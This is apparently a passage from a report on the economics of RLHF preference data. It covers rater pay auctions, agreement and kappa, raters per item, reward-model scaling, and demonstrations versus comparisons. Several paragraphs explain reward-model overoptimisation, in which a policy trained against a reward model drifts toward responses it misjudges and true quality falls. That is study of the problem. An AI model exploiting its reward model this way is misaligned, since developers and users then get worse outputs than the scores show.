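A developer buying labels accepts the lowest bids and pays each winner the lowest losing bid. Suppose four raters offer to judge a comparison for $0.80, $1.00, $1.30 and $2.00, and the developer wants two labels. The first two raters win and each receives $1.30, so neither could have gained by asking for more than the lowest price they would accept.

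*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) proposed an auction for preference data in which language models sell responses. Four models answer each prompt and declare the quality of their answers. The buyer keeps the two best answers as a pair and pays both sellers according to the declared quality of the second-best.

Zhang and Duan simulated this on an existing dataset of about 64,000 prompts, using GPT-4's scores as the declared qualities. The ordinary version pairs the best response with one of the other three at random, whereas the auction version pairs it with the runner-up. With a quarter of the data, the auction pairs produced the better policy, as judged by GPT-4o. With more data, the ordinary pairs did better, probably because the auction leaves out the bad answers a model needs to learn to avoid. When pairs with a larger gap in quality were given more weight, the two methods performed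 equally well.

The auction pairs cost more each, because good responses tend to be longer, but they gave better results on a small budget. Because no seller in the simulation set a price, this is only evidence about how to choose pairs. In a real market, a seller who exaggerates is more likely to win, and the runner-up can also raise its own payment by exaggerating. If the declared qualities are 9, 7, 5 and 4, both winners are paid for a 7, but if the runner-up claimed 8.9, both would be paid for an 8.9. An auction among raters would have a similar weakness, because it would show the developer how little each rater will accept but not how carefully they work.

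### Agreement, accuracy and coverage

The cheapest way to measure label quality is to see how often two raters choose the same response. Two people who guess will agree about half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two researchers on Banerjee's team judged the same 50 helpfulness pairs and the same 50 summary pairs. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs, a kappa of 0.58, but on only 60% of the summary pairs, a kappa of 0.21. With 50 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of six or seven points.

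A higher percentage of agreement can come with a lower kappa. Two LLM judges in the same study agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, more than the two people did, but their kappa was only 0.44. Both judges must have favoured the same side most of the time, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. If errors are independent, each rater was right about 75% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63). Shared mistakes also raise agreement, so the developer needs labels from a more trustworthy source to measure accuracy directly.

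Liu and colleagues checked labels this way, using comparisons that their raters had already verified with search engines and AI tools. People working without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective comparisons, such as questions of fact, and on 76% of subjective ones. The verified labels will contain some errors, and they may favour labellers who use similar tools. Even data supplied by people is worth checking, because training on one popular human dataset made models worse in Banerjee and colleagues' tests.

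To test individual raters, a developer can mix 100 items with known answers into the raters' work. At $7.50 each, the items would cost $750, and the developer can reuse them for every rater. If a rater is right 70% of the time, their measured accuracy on 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the test can detect guessing but can't distinguish a 70% rater from a 75% one.

The importance of accuracy on single items depends on how the ratings are used. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators assess the output of translation systems. For English to Chinese, pairs of translators ranked the systems quite differently on single documents, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. Much of this disagreement averaged out over all the documents they shared, where their rankings had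 a correlation of 0.85.

Coverage, or whose views the labels represent, is harder to express as one number. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language using statistical models that allowed for differences between individual raters and between items. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait, such as age or gender, had a clear effect on its own. Some traits did affect ratings of certain texts. In one dataset, for example, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The patterns varied considerably between datasets.

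This makes it hard to choose a panel in advance. A developer who recruits the right proportions of each age group but has only one person rate each item will have a balanced workforce, but won't be able to see which items the groups disagree on. People may also divide along different lines when they compare chatbot responses than when they judge offensiveness.

### Raters who share a bias

Banerjee and colleagues cite *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2024), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, for evidence that assertiveness and style sway annotators. Annotators may therefore rate a firmly stated error above a correct answer that admits some doubt.

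Reward models have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues tested them on a benchmark that varies the style of the better and worse responses. A leading open reward model with 70 billion parameters chose the better response 92.1% of the time in the easiest style condition and 54.0% in the hardest, little better than guessing. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on carefully filtered comparisons, scored 97.0% and 86.5%. Better labels probably explain part of the improvement, but the two models were also trained on different amounts of data.

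### Deriving the number of raters per item

Suppose that each rater picks the better response 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. These assumptions, and the prices below, are an illustration. A majority of three raters is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 83.7% for five raters and 87.4% for seven. Going from one rater to three adds 8.4 percentage points, from three to five adds 5.3, and from five to seven adds 3.7.

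To compare these gains with the value of new items, we need to measure how much a model learns from each label. If we count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, labels with accuracy p average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At 70% accuracy, the signal is therefore 0.4 times as strong as with error-free labels. The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, so a label is worth roughly (2p − 1)² of an error-free one. At 70% accuracy that is 0.16, so a model learns about as much from 100 such labels as from 16 error-free ones.

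The next table shows this information per dollar spent on an item and its labels, at $1 per label. Items are free in the fourth column, and each costs $3 to prepare in the last column.

| Raters per item | Majority is right | Information per item | Per dollar, free items | Per dollar, $3 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.160 | 0.160 / 1 = 0.160 | 0.160 / 4 = 0.040 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.323 | 0.323 / 3 = 0.108 | 0.323 / 6 = 0.054 |
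| 5 | 83.7% | 0.454 | 0.454 / 5 = 0.091 | 0.454 / 8 = 0.057 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.559 | 0.559 / 7 = 0.080 | 0.559 / 10 = 0.056 |

If items are free, one label per item is best. At $1 per label, the developer can spend $12,000 to label 12,000 items once, which is worth about 1,920 error-free labels, or 2,400 items five times, which is worth about 1,090. If each item costs $3, five labels per item are best. The same $12,000 then pays for 3,000 items with one label each, worth 480 error-free labels, or 1,500 items with five labels each, worth 681.

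Three raters become better than one when an item costs about as much as a label ($0.97 here). Five raters are best when an item costs between $1.91 and $3.62. The differences near these boundaries are small, so a developer who uses seven raters where five would be best loses very little.

Customers had already written most of the prompts used for InstructGPT, and the model generated the responses, so the items were nearly free. By this calculation, it made sense to have only one labeller for most comparisons. But if a physicist spends 30 minutes writing a prompt and another needs five minutes to judge the responses, the item costs as much as six labels. Seven labels per item is then best, by a narrow margin, if the judges are right 70% of the time, while three is best if they are right 90% of the time, because there are fewer errors to correct.

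The measure, (2p − 1)², also equals kappa when chance agreement is 50% and errors are independent. Banerjee and colleagues' kappas of 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summarisation would then mean that one helpfulness label provides nearly three times as much information as one summarisation label.

Whether it is worth hurrying raters can depend on what each item costs. At $15 an hour, a five-minute label costs $1.25 and a three-minute label costs $0.75. Suppose the shorter time lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%. If items are free, the hurried labels give slightly more information per dollar (0.213 against 0.200). If items cost $1 each, the slower labels give more (0.111 against 0.091).

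A developer using three raters per item can save money by asking the third only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third cannot change the majority. If each rater is 70% accurate, this takes an average of 2.42 labels per item instead of 3, and the majority is still right 78.4% of the time. For $3 items, the information per dollar rises from 0.054 to 0.060, which is better than always using five raters. However, labeling takes longer because some items have to go out a second time.

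These estimates assume that raters make errors independently. Suppose an assertive style misleads raters on a fifth of the items, so that only 40% of raters choose the better response on those items, compared with 77.5% on the rest. The average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of seven is now right 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.4% if errors were independent. With a very large panel, it is right only 80% of the time, because each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the misleading items. Better instructions, different raters or a critic that points out the error would help more than extra votes.

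### Experiments on spreading labels

Riley and colleagues used translations to test whether to rate more items or have more raters per item. Three professional translators rated each translation of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. From these ratings, the researchers simulated many smaller studies and checked whether they ranked the systems consistently. They counted a pair of studies as stable only if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study had the same direction in the second.

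For the same number of ratings, rating each document once was consistently more stable than rating half as many documents twice, in both languages. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item. They counted only ratings toward the budget, so items were free, and the calculation above predicts this result for that case. They warn that their raters were experts and that noisier raters might change the result.

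In the same study, giving all the translations of a document to one rater roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with assigning them freely, without buying more ratings. This helped because a strict rater was then strict with every system. Comparisons in RLHF already have this advantage, since one person sees both responses.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with emotion labels for lines of dialogue. Three people had labelled each line. The researchers revealed only some of the labels and measured how well a statistical model predicted the labels for the next line. They compared spreading the revealed labels evenly across lines with revealing all three labels for some lines and none for the others. Spreading them evenly gave better predictions at all five budgets on all three datasets, and the difference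 was statistically significant in 14 of the 15 cases.

This comparison somewhat favours spreading labels across more items, because every line counted towards the score, including those with no labels. A developer who chooses five raters per item would usually prepare fewer items rather than leave most of them unlabelled.

Wen and colleagues also measured how much each additional label on an item helps to predict another person's label. On one dataset, the first label raised the probability that the model gave to the correct prediction by about 79% (a geometric average), and the second raised it by a further 25%. Across the three datasets, the second label was worth between 32% and 38% as much as the first on the logarithmic scale they used. Extra labels still helped, but a developer with unlabelled items would usually do better to label those first.

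### When repeated rating wins

Other studies support using many more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets to find how many items and ratings a developer needs to show reliably that one model performs better than another. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer.

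*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that each rater has habits that carry over from one item to the next. Having a lenient rater judge more items, for example, does not cancel out the leniency. When the paper's simulation included such habits, the best number of raters per item by one measure of error rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters worked on separate batches.

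These results differ from Riley's partly because the ratings have a different purpose. For safety and toxicity, the developer may want to know how opinion divides on each item. One vote cannot show whether 60% or 95% of people find an item offensive. If the true share is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100.

When raters disagree because their preferences differ, a majority vote discards information about that difference. If 80% of users prefer response A and 20% prefer B, a majority of five randomly chosen users picks A 94% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn that A is almost always better. If the developer keeps the individual votes, the model can learn the 80/20 split. It can also learn the split from single votes on many items, but only if the items are similar, and the developer will not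 know whether an odd vote was a mistake or a different opinion.

Most comparisons may not need several labels. When Liu and colleagues had language models classify their comparisons by how controversial they were, 73.8% were rated low, 20.0% medium and 6.2% high. A developer could buy one label for each low-controversy item and five for each of the others, an average of about two per item. Liu and colleagues instead prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those that raters could not decide. This produces cleaner training data but leaves out many of the cases where people's values differ.

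A developer who wants one label per item should still have a second person rate some of the items, because there is no other way to measure how often raters agree. Doing this for 500 comparisons at $1.30 each costs $650. If the raters agree 70% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is about two percentage points.

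## Whether to buy more comparisons, other kinds of feedback or a better model

After deciding how many people should judge each item, a developer must decide how many items to have judged and whether comparisons are the best use of the money. It could instead pay for demonstrations, verified answers, a larger reward model or a larger policy.

### The return on the last dollar

Economists have a standard rule for dividing a budget: at the best split, the last dollar brings the same gain wherever the buyer spends it. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, borrow the economic theory of consumer choice to describe spending on training data. For a developer choosing between comparisons and computing, the rule is

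gain from one more comparison / price of a comparison = gain from one more GPU-hour / price of a GPU-hour

Suppose another $1,000 of comparisons would raise the win rate by 0.2 percentage points and another $1,000 of computing would raise it by 0.5. Moving $1,000 from comparisons to computing then gains about 0.3 points. As the developer keeps moving money, the return on computing usually falls and the return on comparisons rises, until both are, say, 0.3 points per $1,000. At that rate, another point costs about $3,300. The total budget is too large if a point is worth less than that to the developer, and too small if it is worth more.

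The rule describes the best split, but a developer who follows it one step at a time is only sure to find that split if returns shrink steadily. Some purchases bring little gain until they reach a threshold. If the first 2,000 comparisons barely improve a reward model, a developer who tries 500 and sees no improvement will stop too early. Fixed costs cause a similar problem, because spending on recruiting experts or fine-tuning a larger model brings no gain until the developer has paid the full amount.

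The gain from one purchase can also depend on another. Suppose comparisons alone add nothing to the win rate and demonstrations alone add one point, but the two together add six. A developer who tested each purchase separately would reject comparisons. Testing a few complete plans instead of adjusting one item at a time avoids the problem in all these cases.

### Doubling the labels or doubling the model

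In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how much reward models improve with more comparisons and with more parameters. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting raters' choices, while doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points.

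The cost of more comparisons is easy to estimate. Another 64,000 would cost $83,200 at $1.30 each, Banerjee and colleagues' estimate for crowdworkers, or $6,400 at $0.10 each, the lowest price Liu and colleagues reported. The cost of a larger model is harder to estimate because a PPO run uses several networks. Stiennon's team used a policy, a reward model and a third network that estimates future reward, all the same size. Reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days when each network had 6.7 billion parameters. That would cost $13,440 at $1.75 per GPU-hour, the rental price Raghavendra and colleagues give for early 2025, and doubling the size of all three networks would add roughly the same amount.

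| Purchase | Extra cost | Gain in accuracy | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 more comparisons at $1.30 | $83,200 | 1.1 points | $75,600 |
| 64,000 more comparisons at $0.10 | $6,400 | 1.1 points | $5,800 |
| Networks twice as large, one run | $13,440 | 1.8 points | $7,500 |
| Networks twice as large, ten runs | $134,400 | 1.8 points | $74,700 |

For a single run, the larger model is the better purchase unless comparisons cost less than about 13 cents each. But the developer pays for comparisons once and can reuse them in later runs, whereas a larger model makes every run more expensive. If comparisons cost $1.30 each, the two options cost the same per point after about ten runs. These figures probably overstate the cost of the larger model, because newer GPUs need fewer hours and a developer could enlarge only the reward model.

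The cost per point also depends on the starting point. Doubling from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 costs only $10,400, or about $9,500 per point, and each further doubling costs twice as much for the same gain. When every doubling brings the same gain and costs are proportional to size, dividing the budget in proportion to each option's gain per doubling satisfies the last-dollar rule. Here that means spending 1.1 / (1.1 + 1.8), or 38%, on labels.

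At the prices in the first and third rows, 64,000 comparisons and one run with the 6.7-billion-parameter networks cost $96,640, and labels account for 86% of that. Under the 38% rule, the same money would buy about 28,000 comparisons and one run with 30-billion-parameter networks. The smaller dataset would lower accuracy by 1.3 points and the larger model would raise it by 3.9, for a net gain of 2.6. This gain is an extrapolation, because 30 billion parameters is more than twice the largest size that Stiennon's team tested.

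The gains can't continue forever, because raters disagree. In this dataset, two raters agreed 72% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single person. Collecting three labels per comparison and taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label so that it could cover more items. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and removing the raters who agreed least with others did not help.

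Stiennon's team also found that raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on demonstrations. Feedback therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in policy size did on this task, although part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so we can't tell from these results whether buying comparisons was better than buying more demonstrations.

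### The overoptimisation law

Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well a reward model judges responses similar to its training data. As a policy is trained against the reward model, its responses become less and less like that data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this training can go before the true quality of the responses falls.

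Measuring true quality with people would have taken too many labels, so the researchers replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and its score counted as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one.

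They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality was

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The term with α is the gain the policy would make if the reward model stayed equally reliable. The term with β is the loss from drifting towards responses that the reward model misjudges. Both terms depend on the reward model. The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

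Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more than that reduces the gain.

For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 7.4 and the gain is 0.74. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.09, the peak moves to d = 10.3 and the gain rises to 0.93. A 10% reduction in β therefore raises the best achievable gain by about 26%. The KL divergence at the peak almost doubles, so the policy can also train for longer. (The two methods use very different amounts of KL for the same improvement, so their values of d are not comparable.)

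Gao and colleagues give an example of overoptimisation with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it ranked a sentence about a tornado highest, which had a higher predicted reward than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and the top response out of 30,000, a definition of a pothole, had a higher gold score than the sponge.

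The reward model makes two kinds of error. Some errors are random, and choosing the response with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. If the errors vary as much as true quality does and both follow a bell curve, only half of the predicted improvement is real. Random errors of this kind reduce the gain but cannot make quality fall. Quality falls mainly because the model misjudges responses unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every comparison it learned from, but they stop being better beyond some length.

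β fell smoothly and predictably as reward models got larger. In reinforcement learning, α stayed the same at every size, so a larger reward model helped only by reducing the loss from drift. More comparisons also raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation, but the team found no equally clean formula for the effect of data.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing, which gives an average training penalty of 0.693 (ln 2) per comparison. With 2,000 comparisons, the penalty on new data was 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Reusing labels therefore can't get a developer past the threshold. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to reach it, although the team notes that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results.

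Weak evidence also suggests that two reward models with the same loss on new data hold up equally well when a policy is optimised against them, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. If this is right, a developer can compare buying more labels with using a larger reward model by training only the reward models, which takes far less computation than also training a policy against each.

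The formula also predicts how much collecting new labels during training would help. If the developer retrains the reward model k times, and each round covers an equal share of the total drift, the gain rises by β × d × ln k. With β = 0.1, d = 7.4 and four rounds, this adds about 1.0 to the earlier gain of 0.74. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β are the same in every round. Keeping them the same may require a full batch of labels each time, so four rounds could cost four times as much as one.

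Direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

Gao's experiments used the gold model to define true quality, so they leave out any difference between what raters choose and what the developer wants, such as a bias that raters share.

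### Newer measurements of what comparisons add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly

gain = constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

The square root of a logarithm comes from selecting the best of many responses. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 responses is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. Comparisons help a developer find the best responses, but the gains shrink as the pool grows.

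The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best true quality that each could reach was measured. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a square root 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%. With random errors in a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95%, and the plain logarithm did equally well for the smallest model.

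Returns shrink very quickly, whichever of the two logarithmic curves is right. Under the square-root version, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but costs ten times as much. This agrees with the 2020 finding of a roughly constant gain per doubling. It gives less support to the threshold of 2,000, because a smooth curve fits the results from 600 comparisons upwards. Newer pretrained models probably need fewer examples to get started.

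In the formula, the gains from more comparisons and from more policy drift also depend on each other in an extreme way. If K is smaller than ln M, more comparisons add nothing until the developer lets the policy drift further. If ln M is smaller, more drift adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. The developer should therefore raise the two together, but ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

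Aouad and colleagues selected among responses from a fixed model, or reweighted them to imitate ideal reinforcement learning, instead of training a policy. They also did not use human labels. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality, so active selection might do better.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, examined the rest of the pipeline in more than 20 training runs, with models of 9 to 200 billion parameters. They conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. More data for the reward model may still be worth buying. On mathematics, their reward models improved almost linearly as the training set grew from about 1,400 to 11,000 questions. For the same number of training examples, more questions worked better than more solutions to each question. The labels recorded whether an answer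 was correct, so these results may not apply to raters' preferences.

The returns from policy training levelled off. With more than 200,000 prompts, scores on mathematics and coding improved early and then hardly changed, even though the predicted reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that increasing the amount of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance, and attributes this to a scarcity of good prompts. Policy training needs no raters, so neither result is a reason to buy fewer comparisons.

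A larger reward model gave modest gains. The starting policy in Hou's experiments averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. The table shows the averages after PPO.

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four responses per prompt, and the extra responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model. Together they added 1.3 points, less than the 1.9 a developer would expect from summing the separate gains.

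The smaller reward model gave better results on a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one learned the errors in the preference data. If so, a developer may need better labels before a larger reward model is worth its cost, at least for tasks without a correct answer.

Larger policies also gained less from the same feedback. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The smaller gain is not a reason to avoid larger policies, because they perform better to begin with, but a developer who moves to one should not expect the old reward model to add as much.

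### Annotating or distilling a larger model

A larger model can also supply the training data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, known as the teacher. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compared spending a fixed budget on human labels for a small model with spending it on fine-tuning a teacher and having the teacher label more data. Distillation was the better use of the budget in almost all cases, with the cost of computing included.

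The exceptions occurred at small budgets. Some budgets were too small to cover fine-tuning the teacher, so human annotation was the only choice. Others covered the teacher but left little money for labelling, and human annotation sometimes gave better results in those cases, for example on one dataset with a budget of $100.

Suppose that fine-tuning the teacher costs $150, a human label costs $0.50 and a teacher's label costs $0.001. With $100, the developer can buy 200 human labels but can't afford to fine-tune the teacher. With $200, the developer can buy either 400 human labels or the fine-tuned teacher and 50,000 of its labels. Looking at what one more dollar would buy at $100 doesn't show which plan is better, so the developer has to price the whole teacher plan, including fine-tuning.

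The fixed cost matters less now, because a developer can often rent a capable general model and pay only for what it writes. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o write solutions for the mathematics task in their study at $0.0023 each. But developers of the most capable models have no larger teacher to copy.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues ran the experiment that was too expensive for Stiennon's team. In more than 1,000 training runs, they split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons, giving demonstrations 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples. The models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, learned from the demonstrations first and then from the comparisons, mostly through direct preference optimisation. The four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

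With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixture contained more comparisons, often three for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the budget's size. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

However, leaving out demonstrations gave poor results, especially in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. In one test, they kept the total at 10,000 mathematics examples and made 1,000, 100 or none of them demonstrations. Using demonstrations for under 10% of the examples improved results on GSM8k, a standard set of school mathematics problems, by 15% to 20%.

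The likely cause is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training data contained solutions in numbered steps, but the pretrained model often replied with just an answer. Moving to numbered steps was a large departure, so the model learned the new format badly from comparisons alone. A small number of demonstrations changed the starting model before training on comparisons began. Weakening the penalty also helped a little, which supports this explanation.

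In one test problem, the correct price for a pair of boots is $104. The pretrained model gave only the answer $200. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote out steps but soon began repeating the same line. After 1,000 demonstrations, it used the right format but subtracted where it should have added, and got $94. After 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 comparisons, it got both the format and the answer right. This is only one problem, but average response lengths show a similar pattern. Responses in the training data averaged 457 characters. The model's responses averaged 568 after comparisons alone and a much closer 446 after demonstrations and comparisons.

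These results are based on the number of examples, not their price. The team estimated that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, based on what it paid for GPT-4o and published prices for human work. It then recalculated the results for mathematics and instruction-following, assuming that a demonstration costs anywhere from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. In most cases, it was still best to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

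When demonstrations cost more than comparisons, "under 10%" means something different as a share of the budget than as a share of the examples. If a demonstration costs $10 and a comparison $1, 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons cost $19,000. The demonstrations are 10% of the examples but 53% of the cost. Spending 10% of the same budget on demonstrations would buy only 190. A developer facing these prices should try 100 or 200 demonstrations first, and buy another only if it would improve the model more than ten comparisons would.

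How far this advice extends to larger models is uncertain. The experiments did not count the cost of training, which was reasonable for small models because fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took about an hour on one GPU and cost $1.75, or less than $0.0002 per example. GPT-4o judged two of the four tasks and may have biases. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. A model that already writes step-by-step solutions may need fewer demonstrations, or none.

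### Splitting a budget between true labels and preferences

Raters can sometimes find the correct answer instead of comparing two candidates. For example, a content moderator can quickly judge which of two AI risk scores for a post seems closer to the truth, or investigate the post and establish the true score. Dong and colleagues' method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, divides a budget between these two kinds of feedback.

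Each item comes with two free guesses from AI models. A preference costs 1 unit and shows which guess is closer. A true label costs ρ units, and it also reveals the preference, since anyone who knows the truth can see which guess is closer. The budget constraint is

ρ × number of true labels + number of items with only a preference ≤ budget

The developer first buys true labels for a pilot sample. These show how much the guesses and preferences reveal about the truth, and therefore how the variance of the final estimate depends on what the developer buys. A program then searches for the purchase probabilities that minimise this variance within the budget. An item with unusual features might have a 30% chance of getting a true label, and a routine item a 2% chance. To correct for this uneven selection, the final estimate gives more weight to true labels from items that were unlikely to get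 one.

Dong and colleagues prove that some true labels are necessary whenever they contain information that preferences lack. As the share of true labels approaches zero, the variance grows without limit. For example, if the two guesses are 10 and 14 and the rater prefers 14, the developer learns only that the true value is above 12. It could be 13 or 40, and no number of such judgements will show which. A reward model has to learn only the differences between responses, so this result does not prove that RLHF needs demonstrations. The result matters more when the developer wants to know whether either response is good enough.

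In the simpler version of the method, which sets only the overall proportions, preferences belong in the best mixture whenever

price of a true label / price of a preference > information from a true label / information from a preference

Information here means what a true label or a preference adds to the free guesses. If a true label adds 8 units and a preference adds 3, the true label adds about 2.7 times as much, so a developer who pays ten times as much for it should buy some preferences too. This is the last-dollar rule applied to precision instead of win rate.

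The researchers tested the method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the guesses. True labels cost between 20 and 200 times as much as preferences. The version that chose item by item gave the narrowest confidence intervals, followed by the version that set only the proportions. Both gave clearly narrower intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels. The intervals from all the methods contained the reference value about 90% of the time, as intended.

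The study's preferences contained no rater errors because the researchers calculated them from the human scores, so real preferences would probably be less useful. The pilot's 1,000 true labels were also expensive. They cost as much as 100,000 preferences at a price ratio of 100, and the method leaves them out of the final estimate. Labelling all 2,000 items in the main stage would have cost only twice as much as the pilot, so the method makes most sense for a developer who already has some verified answers or has far more items to label.

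## Dividing the labelling between people and AI

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, one human comparison costs the same as 127 AI comparisons for helpfulness, or 67 for summarisation. A developer can have people label everything, have an AI label everything, or divide the items between them. A developer who divides the items must decide how many to give to people and which ones.

### The same number of labels

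Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training policies on human feedback and on AI feedback for summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. *RLAIF*, the first version of the paper, reported that raters preferred each policy's summaries to a supervised baseline's about 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two win rates on summarisation or helpful dialogue, and raters who compared the two policies directly had no preference. AI feedback did better on harmless dialogue.

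Lee and colleagues improved on the supervised baseline even when the AI labeller was the same model they were about to train, so the labeller did not need to be a stronger model. They got better results still when a language model scored each response directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. This removes the step of training a reward model, but the developer then pays for a language model to judge every response the policy writes.

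Banerjee and colleagues point out that Lee's team matched the number of human and AI labels but not their cost. At 2026 prices, 10,000 human labels for helpfulness cost $13,000 and 10,000 AI labels cost $102. If the resulting policies are equally good, the AI labels are the better choice, but the comparison doesn't show what the developer could have done with the $12,898 saved.

### The same amount of money

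Banerjee and colleagues therefore compared human and AI labelling at equal cost. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on helpfulness and summarisation, with budgets from $100 to $1,000. They added a $13,000 budget for human data, because $1,000 bought too few examples to train on properly. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, then was trained on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation. An LLM judge compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

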